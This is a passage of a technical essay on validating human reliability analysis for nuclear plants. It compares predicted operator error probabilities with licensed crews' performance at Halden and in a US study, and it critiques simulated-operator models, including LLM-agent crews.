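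The best reply is HUNTER's simulation of the standard tube rupture, which used the times for small tasks to calculate a reasonable time for a long procedure carried out by other crews. Calculating from known parts can produce new information, just as an engineer who knows the strength of steel still has to work out whether a bridge will stand. The reply works for time because the durations of successive steps add up, but it works less well for errors because a crew that misunderstands the plant can carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong thing.

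The COGMIF researchers argue that new reactors have unfamiliar control rooms and little operating history, so existing methods also rely on guesswork. They also point out that broad psychological evidence supports ACT-R. Both points are fair, but they support using ACT-R's memory failures to predict errors, which COGMIF has not yet done.

TEAM-SimHRA's developers defend its moderator by comparing it to the norms and social pressures that constrain a real crew without appearing in a transcript. They add that they told no agent to suppress its own dissent, and that the two accidents produced different patterns. For example, commitment to a wrong diagnosis averaged 4.4 out of 10 for Three Mile Island and 0.2 for Chernobyl. But the role descriptions also differed between the accidents, so some difference was to be expected. The comparison with social norms also fails in an important respect,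 because the moderator checks the agents against a record of how the accident unfolded, which no real crew had.

### What would count as independent

A comparison is independent only if the human results did not influence the model. The simplest way to ensure this is for developers to publish their predictions before the crews enter the simulator. The crews should be licensed operators, and at least some of the accidents should differ from those used for calibration. The predictions should cover the spread of times and the number of failures as well as the average time, and should be more accurate than those of a simpler method such as SPAR-H.

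A language model should be tested on a scenario it cannot have read about, without a moderator that knows the outcome. It should also be tested on cases in which crews succeeded. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, much as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later, but the operators recognised the problem and isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. A simulated crew that took more than two hours in both cases would be following the pattern of accident stories rather than reproducing how crews behave. Because Davis-Besse is also in the published record, this check would be useful but not fully independent.

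Testing a simulated operator against rare errors requires many trials. It would take roughly 1,700 opportunities with real operators to find out whether the human error probability for E-0 is closer to COGMIF's 0.0087 or SPAR-H's 0.0039. Difficult scenarios need far fewer. In the complex tube rupture at Halden, half of the 14 crews failed to isolate the leaking steam generator within the 25 minutes allowed. HUNTER's simulation stopped about seven procedure steps before that point. If its developers had continued it and predicted in advance how many crews would miss the limit, 14 crews would have been enough to refute a predicted failure rate of 1 in 100.

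## Testing error predictions against real crews

Two large experiments have compared analysts' predictions with the performance of licensed crews. In the first, the Halden experiment that supplied the crew times for testing HUNTER, fourteen crews from one plant worked through simulated accidents in late 2006. Without seeing the results, teams of analysts then predicted how the crews had done. The NRC published the details in three volumes, covering a pilot phase, nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. It published the overall conclusions in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

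### Fourteen crews and thirteen teams

Each crew faced both accidents in a standard and a complex version. In the complex tube rupture, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation instruments that normally detect a ruptured tube did not work. In the complex loss of feedwater, the water level readings for two of the three steam generators were falsely high. The researchers could analyse only ten crews' runs for the loss of feedwater because of simulator problems.

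Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 analyses using 13 methods or combinations of methods, including SPAR-H, ATHEANA and several descendants of THERP. Each team received the procedures, scenario descriptions and information about the crews' training. For each human failure event, the team submitted an HEP, the conditions it expected to cause trouble and an account of how a crew might fail.

To avoid bias, Halden's staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and a separate group of assessors summarised the predictions before seeing the crews' results. This protection was weaker in the second half of the study, because the analysts had already discussed some of the tube rupture results at a workshop.

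The table shows how many crews failed at each action, usually by not completing it in time.

| Action | Standard version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor's circuit | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the circuit's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 | Not tested |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that the display shows as open | Not tested | 0 of 7 |
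| Shut off a leaking relief valve that the display shows as closed | Not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start feed and bleed within 25 minutes after they boil dry | No crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

The relief valve gave the clearest result. After using it to lower the pressure, each crew tried to close it, but it stayed slightly open. The crew then had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose display showed the relief valve as open closed the second valve in time, but none of the seven whose display showed it as closed did. If the display had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in that group would have been 1 in 3,432.

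A similar display had misled the operators at Three Mile Island. At Halden, however, the five-minute limit made failure almost certain, because clearer signs of the leak appeared only later. The test shows how strongly a false display affects crews in the first few minutes, but not how long they would have taken to find the leak.

### What so few crews can show

For the easier actions, 14 crews are too few to estimate the human error probability (HEP) precisely. If the true value is 0.01, the chance that none of the 14 fails is 0.99¹⁴, or 0.87. If it is 0.1, the chance is still 0.23. The NRC calculated that no failures among 14 crews is compatible with any HEP from about 0.0001 to 0.13, a range so wide that nearly every prediction fell inside it. The same problem limits estimates of rare error rates from training records.

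Difficult actions are more informative. With seven failures among 14 crews, a similar calculation gives an HEP between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, which rules out a prediction of 0.01.

To learn more from the easier actions, the researchers also ranked the actions by difficulty, using near misses and visible confusion as well as failures. They based the ranking only on the crews' performance, so the predictions could not influence it. The ranking uses more evidence than a count of failures, but it depends more on judgement.

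The crews also worked in unusual conditions. Each had only three people and used computer screens instead of the panels it had at its own plant. They lacked the operator who normally looks after the turbine side, so they had less time to watch the steam generators. The failure rate of seven in ten at feed and bleed may therefore be higher than it would be for a full crew.

### Order, size and cause

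A prediction can be right about the order of the HEPs, their size, or the cause of the failures, and each is useful for a different decision. A designer needs the right order to find the most error-prone action, and HEPs of roughly the right size to decide whether a plant needs another pump or whether its total risk is below a limit. Choosing a remedy requires the right cause. For example, an analyst who correctly gave the hidden valve leak an HEP near 1 but blamed poor training would lead the designer to retrain the crews when the valve needed a better display.

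Ranking actions by HEP can also put their risks in the wrong order, because risk depends on how often each action is needed and on the consequences of failure. Suppose operators fail at one action 1 time in 10 but need it once in 10,000 years, and fail at another 1 time in 100 but need it once a century. If the consequences are the same, the second action contributes ten times as much risk. A designer setting priorities therefore needs HEP values accurate enough for this comparison.

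As a group, the Halden teams ranked the actions by difficulty fairly well. Their HEPs for the tube rupture generally fell, correctly, from the hardest action to the fourth hardest, but barely distinguished among the easier ones. Individual teams were less reliable. Many ranked the actions in the wrong order, and some gave similar HEPs to actions of very different difficulty.

The teams did worse at predicting the size of the error probabilities. Even excluding the highest and lowest predictions for each action, their estimates differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. Many teams also underestimated the error probabilities for the hardest actions. One of these teams, using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, predicted an HEP of 0.025 for the valve that the display showed as closed. If that were correct and the crews failed independently,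 the chance of all seven failing would be about six in a trillion.

A crew following an emergency procedure still has to interpret readings, choose between steps and decide when to stop. This team had assumed that such crews no longer needed to diagnose anything, so it estimated only errors in carrying out the steps. Other teams made similar assumptions.

The NRC found no method whose estimates were consistently too high or too low. This undermines the practice of using a simple method to screen out unimportant actions before analysing the rest in detail, which is safe only if the simple method's estimates err on the pessimistic side. ASEP's developer said its estimates generally would, but at Halden they were far too optimistic for some of the actions that most needed detailed analysis.

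Teams that searched for specific ways to fail, as ATHEANA analysts do, often described the causes of the crews' difficulties well. The complex loss of feedwater scenario shows how much detail this takes. Under the procedure, crews had to start feed and bleed when the level in two steam generators fell below 12 percent, but two of the three readings were stuck above that level. Crews were also busy trying to restore feedwater with another set of pumps, which the scenario made impossible. Of the seven crews that failed, two suspected the readings but kept working on the pumps, and five did not recognise the problem. Three of those five had not displayed the trends that could have revealed it.

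Better explanations of the causes of error did not reliably produce better human error probabilities (HEPs), because analysts still had to use judgement to turn each explanation into a number. But for a designer choosing a remedy, such an explanation is more useful than an accurate HEP without one.

### A second chance that proved easier

The seven crews that missed the first deadline for feed and bleed all started it within the next 25 minutes. They now had more time, the work on the pumps no longer competed for their attention, and the false readings had become flat lines on the trend display, which made them look suspicious. Most of the teams making predictions had expected the second chance to be harder, because they used THERP's dependence equations.

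Seven successes are strong evidence against high dependence, under which each second failure would be at least 50 percent likely, so the chance of seven successes would be less than 1 percent. They are compatible with moderate dependence, under which the chance is about one in three.

The NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to how the plant and the crew's information change after a first failure. The newer dependence guidance by Kichline and colleagues tells analysts to consider what the failure changes, but its screening formula can only raise the human error probability (HEP) for the second action. An analyst who expects the situation to become clearer after the first failure has to recalculate the HEP from the new conditions.

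### Several teams using the same method

At Halden, only SPAR-H was applied by two teams, so the assessors could rarely tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the people using it. One SPAR-H team counted false readings as complexity, with a multiplier of at most 5, while the other counted the same readings as a display problem, with a multiplier of up to 50. The first team also usually left out diagnosis, so it started from an HEP of 0.001 instead of 0.01. With no other adjustments, these choices could give the same situation an HEP of 0.005 or 0.5.

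In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effect of the analyst from that of the method by having nine teams use four methods. Two teams used ASEP, two used SPAR-H and two used ATHEANA. The other three combined decision trees for the causes of error with HCR/ORE, a method that estimates the chance of a late response from crews' response times. The teams analysed five human failure events in three scenarios, which four crews at a US plant faced in its training simulator. One event produced no crew data.

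The predictions varied less than at Halden, and in most cases followed the order of difficulty. It may have helped that the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew and interview trainers, which the Halden teams could not do, and that some had taken part in the earlier study. Some differences remained, and the visits created some of them because teams came away from the interviews with different impressions.

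Some of the agreement was also superficial. Forester and colleagues found teams that used the same method and reached similar HEPs for different reasons, or divided the total differently between diagnosis and action. Suppose two teams both predict an HEP of 0.02, but one attributes it mostly to a confusing display and the other to awkward controls. A fault tree would show the same probability for both, but a designer would change different parts of the control room depending on which analysis they followed.

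The researchers traced some differences to methods that gave too little guidance on dividing up a task or estimating how long it takes. Others came from the analysts, who differed, for example, in how readily they assumed that a crew would correct its mistakes. Others arose when a method had no suitable factor for a problem and analysts had to use a less suitable one. Clearer guidance should reduce these differences but will not remove the need for judgement. A designer could also ask a second team to analyse the few actions that contribute most to the risk, and compare the teams' reasons as well as their totals.

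The US study is much better evidence about analysts than about the accuracy of their human error probabilities (HEPs). Even if all four crews succeed at an action, the upper 95 percent bound on its HEP is 53 percent.

### Checks on newer methods

The Halden results led the NRC and EPRI to combine the strengths of several methods in a new one, from which IDHEAS-ECA later developed. The Halden crews' performance can provide a rough check on its error estimates. In the standard loss of feedwater, all ten crews started feed and bleed in time. The HEP of 0.0082 in the IDHEAS-ECA worked example would give a 92 percent chance of this, and the highest estimate from American training records, 0.061, would give 53 percent, so ten crews are too few to show which estimate is more accurate.

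The complex version is a harder test. At IDHEAS-ECA's base probability of 0.3 for misleading information, the chance of seven or more failures among ten crews would be about 1 percent. This shows that the base value alone would have been too low for these crews. It does not refute the method, because an analyst would raise the 0.3 to account for the competing work and the missing crew member. Neither comparison is a blind prediction, because the method came after the experiment.

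Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, more broadly checked three Bayesian networks designed for the Phoenix method. The networks represent how errors arise in gathering information, making decisions and carrying out actions. Levine compared their structure with expert opinion and accident accounts from ATHEANA, and their probabilities with experience at German nuclear plants. Levine also compared the networks with the crews' performance and the other methods' predictions in the US study. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible because an accident account can support a claim about a cause but not an error rate. The comparison with the US study was not blind either, because its results had been public since 2016.

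### The same plant with a third less risk

The choice of method for estimating operator error can change the calculated risk of a whole plant. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) tested this on the fault model of the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland. They changed only the method for estimating diagnosis errors in 25 operator actions, and the calculated frequency of core damage fell by about 33 percent.

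The original model used THERP's diagnosis curve, on which the error probability falls as the available time grows. The alternative, HCR/ORE, calculates the chance of a late response with the same formula as EMBRACE, but its spread between crews depends on the type of response. The analyst starts with a nominal median response time and adjusts it for the crew's experience and stress, and for the quality of the displays and controls. For one action, stress and a mediocre interface raised the median from 60 minutes to 111.

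Of the 25 HEPs, 12 fell, 11 rose and two stayed the same. The largest rise was from 0.0045 to 0.053, almost twelvefold, and the largest fall was from 0.014 to 0.0034. The paper also lists percentage changes, but these do not match its HEPs. Since the total risk fell, the reductions must have affected the more important accident sequences. A designer looking only at the total would miss that some actions now appeared much more dangerous.

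The comparison does not show which method is right, because Kancev and Hausherr did not test either against real crews. Ideally, HCR/ORE uses response times from the plant's own simulator, but Kancev and Hausherr took their values for the spread between crews from experiments published in 1990. The method also assumes that a crew with enough time will eventually reach the right diagnosis. The Halden crews that relied on false level readings show why this can be too optimistic.

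### Whether there is an error rate to predict

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker raise a more basic objection. They argue that people call an action "human error" in hindsight because of how it turned out, although it usually made sense at the time. On this view, errors, unlike pump failures, are not a kind of event with a stable probability. Hollnagel nevertheless developed CREAM, one of the methods tested at Halden, which estimates error probabilities from working conditions.

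The Halden results give the objection some support. In the standard tube rupture, one of the 14 crews took too long to isolate the leaking steam generator, and four others finished less than two minutes before the limit. With a limit two minutes shorter, the same behaviour would have produced a failure rate of 36 percent instead of 7 percent. The NRC set some of its limits from trainers' expectations and acknowledges that this could make the definition of failure somewhat artificial. Its summary counts all 14 crews as successful at this action, including the one that exceeded the limit.

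Success was just as hard to interpret. Of the three crews that started feed and bleed in time in the complex scenario, two did so because their own actions had raised the reactor's pressure until it met another of the procedure's criteria for starting. Only the third recognised the false readings, and the expert observer gave it the lowest possible mark because it then waited too long to act.

An analyst can answer part of the objection by defining failure in terms of the plant before anyone knows the outcome. For example, an observer can use the simulator's records to check whether "feed and bleed has not started when the steam generators boil dry", without judging who is to blame. The analyst has to state the conditions because the probability of failure depends on them, but the relief valve results show that crews can behave very consistently under given conditions. Hollnagel and Dekker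 are right that operators have no fixed error rate, but a fault model needs only a probability for a defined event in a defined situation.

Another reply is that even inaccurate HEPs can show where a system is weakest. The NRC considers the relative values sufficient for many uses of a fault model. This works only if different methods rank the actions similarly, and at Gösgen they only partly did. The two actions that tied for the highest HEP under THERP fell to joint sixth under HCR/ORE, while another rose from twelfth to fourth. Still, five of the seven most error-prone actions were the same under both methods, so a designer could reasonably examine those five first.
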